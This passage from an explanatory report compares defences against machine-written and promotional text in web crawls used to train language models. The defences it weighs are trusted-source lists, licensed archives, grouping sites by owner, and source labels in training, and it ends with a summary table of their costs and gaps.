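For public web pages, established companies have a smaller advantage than this argument suggests, because Common Crawl's archive goes back to 2008 and anyone can download it. That archive could shrink if publishers persuade Common Crawl to delete their old pages. The argument is stronger for emails, private messages and other text that was never public. But the privacy objection is also strongest for that text, since few people who wrote an email in 2015 agreed to put it in a shared training collection. The proposal also depends on how much damage newer text does to models, and no published measurement on real crawls has shown enough damage to justify forcing companies to hand over clean text.

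### Trusted sources and links

A developer could keep only pages from sites with a good reputation instead of restricting a corpus by date. The most mechanical way to do this is to select sites by links or domain endings. The table is based on the August 2026 crawl and the estimates by Visokay and colleagues, and includes their detector for comparison.

| Pages kept | Machine-written share | Human-written pages lost |
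|---|---|---|
| All pages | 24% | None |
| Best-linked 1% of domains | About 18% | 68% |
| Best-linked 0.001% of domains | 12% | 97% |
| .gov and .edu | About 6% | Nearly all |
| Pages that Open Pangram does not flag | About 8% | 4.5% |

The 18% figure is a rough calculation based on how much each group of sites contributed to the growth in machine-written text. The last row applies the detector's error rates for English to the whole crawl, which overstates its accuracy because it misses far more machine-written text in other languages.

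Links are a weak guide to whether a person or a machine wrote a page. Keeping only the best-linked 1% of domains removes about 78% of the machine-written pages, but it also removes 68% of the human-written ones, so it is only a little better than deleting pages at random. The .gov and .edu endings are a much better guide, but sites with those endings have far too little text to fill a corpus. Their machine-written share is also rising, from between 2% and 3% in early 2024 to about 6%.

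Selecting text by the reputation of its source has other advantages that these figures don't measure. A site with editors may correct its mistakes, and a laboratory that tests dehumidifiers publishes measurements that nobody else has. A new chatbot can suddenly make a style-based detector ineffective, but it doesn't change which laboratories have testing equipment. Copied errors are the harm with the best evidence, and a short list of sources that do their own testing could help more with them than a perfect detector.

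Even good lists let some machine-written text through. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published in the summer of 2025. About 9% of the articles showed signs of AI use, mostly in small local papers.

A larger problem is that these rules exclude legitimate sites. The least-linked sites include an Elks Lodge in Florida, a financial planner in Argentina and a city council in Zurich. A person would call the city council an authoritative source, but a rule based on links would discard it along with the content farms. Selecting only .gov and .edu pages would also exclude most governments and universities outside the United States, because they use other domain endings. The resulting corpus would contain a lot of text about how institutions describe the world and very little from people who do practical work, such as repairing boilers.

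A developer could extend a hand-picked list through links, as TrustRank did for search. Common Crawl publishes a map of links between domains, so the calculation would take little computing power, but the method would handle new sites and expired domains poorly, as TrustRank did.

Large platforms are also difficult to judge by domain, because trusting the domain means trusting everyone who can open an account there. WordPress.org and Wix are among the best-linked domains, and the Chinese GEO network published on Bilibili, which search engines index well. A developer has to judge each account or blog individually, with far fewer links as evidence.

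The developer can also use a list of trusted sources to give some pages more weight, without excluding the rest. Curation already repeats pages from favoured groups, so a trusted source can count several times while the rabbit breeder still counts once. The corpus loses far fewer human writers this way, but it keeps most of the machine-written text.

### Licensed archives

Some publishers sell access to their archives. Many of the more accurate news outlets block AI crawlers, so a licence may be the only way for a developer to use their work with permission. The publisher also has information that a crawl can leave uncertain, such as when each article appeared, who wrote it and whether the paper later corrected it. A contract can require the publisher to mark or exclude anything that a model wrote.

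Developers who license news archives mainly gain reliability rather than volume, because the archives are small compared with a crawl. Even ten times as much text from outlets rated high for accuracy would make up less than 3% of the 2025 part of FineWeb. Developers can repeat that text during training, but they would still have to get most of their corpus elsewhere.

Price is the other obstacle. A company like OpenAI can afford to pay newspapers, but a university team usually cannot, so a general move to licensed text would widen the gap that worries Burden and colleagues. Small publishers, such as a plumber, a local choir or a reviewer with one good page about dehumidifiers, are also unlikely to receive an offer for their text.

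### Grouping pages by owner

Someone who publishes a hundred sites can give them different designs and writing styles, but the money still has to go to the same bank account. Shared advertising IDs reveal some of these owners, as He and Govindan showed. Once a developer has confirmed that a few sites in a group are mostly machine-written, it can inspect or remove the rest together.

Tang and colleagues identified accounts in the Chinese GEO network by their behaviour rather than by payment details. Their rule counted an account as a member if it promoted several of the network's clients, shared copied titles with another account for the same client, or posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts. To test the rule, a person who had not seen these signals labelled 72 accounts based on their full lists of articles. By these labels, about 92% of the accounts the rule accepted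 belonged to the network, and the rule found about 92% of the accounts that belonged to it.

The search relied on clients' names, so it missed accounts that none of those names led to. Tang and colleagues estimate that it found about 66% of the accounts it could have reached on Bilibili and 90% on the smallest of the three platforms. They conclude that defences based on the text alone are insufficient, because each placement looks like an ordinary article and only the pattern across accounts reveals the network.

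Grouping sites by advertising ID misses most of the sites that are mainly machine-written, because they share no ID with another site. Many sites that do share an ID will belong to honest publishers with several titles. Tang and colleagues had to set aside 51 genuine news outlets that had carried sponsored articles. The developer also has to collect IDs from the raw pages, because text extraction removes the advertising code.

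Once a developer knows which pages belong to a group, it can keep one of them instead of deleting them all. In the earlier example, 20 guides with the same wrong noise figure outnumbered three reviewers with the right one, which gave the wrong figure a probability of 87%. If 18 of the guides belong to one owner and the developer keeps only one of those, three pages have the wrong figure and three have the right one, so the wrong figure's probability falls to 50%. The developer can do this without knowing which figure is correct or whether a model wrote the guides.

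### Training with source labels

A developer can also keep every page and give the model its address. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) presents a method called MeCo, which reports faster learning from two stages of training:

- For the first 90% of training, each document starts with its source, for example "URL: en.wikipedia.org". The model sees the address but receives no training in predicting it, because early experiments suggested that this slightly hurt its performance.
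- For the last 10%, the developer leaves the addresses out, so that the finished model also works on text without them.

Every crawl records the addresses, so using them takes almost no extra work. They may help because, as Allen-Zhu and Li suggested, a model could learn which sites contain useful facts.

This should work best for sites with many pages, such as Wikipedia, which has millions a model can learn from. In the two least-linked groups that Visokay and colleagues sampled, the median domain had between 9 and 28 pages. A model can learn very little about the reliability of a hair salon's site from nine pages. A content farm that spreads its articles over many small domains would give the model equally little evidence about each one.

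An address also doesn't show whether a site has changed owners. If the Center for Governmental Studies published sound research for ten years and its old domain now carries articles about tattoos, both kinds of page have the same label. Adding the date each page was first captured would separate them. A developer could also add the result of a watermark check instead of removing marked text, so that the model could learn how far to rely on it. No published study has tested either addition on commercial pages, and the labels would still leave false claims in the training text, giving the model only a chance to connect each claim with its source.

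### Comparing the defences

The table compares the methods for a developer who is building a corpus from a crawl.

| Defence | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Long, unedited text from marked models | Unmarked models, older output, full rewrites | Access to the detectors | Model providers |
| Signed record | Forged or altered files | Plain text copied onto a page | Checking pages before extraction | Toolmakers and publishers |
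| Legally required label | Pages whose publishers obey the law | Most product guides in the EU, dishonest publishers anywhere | Little for the developer | Publishers, platforms and regulators |
| Date of first capture | Nearly all chatbot output | Older spam and machine translation | No recent knowledge | Whoever holds the archive |
| Trusted-source list or link score | Sites without a reputation | Model output on trusted sites and large platforms | Most human-written pages | Nobody |
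| Licensed archive | Text from unknown publishers | Undisclosed AI use by the publisher | Fees | Publishers |
| Grouping by owner | Networks of sites or accounts | Owners with one site or hidden links | Analysing raw pages and posting patterns | Nobody, though platforms could help |
| Source labels in training | Large sites with consistently poor text | Small sites and sites that changed hands | Very little | Nobody |
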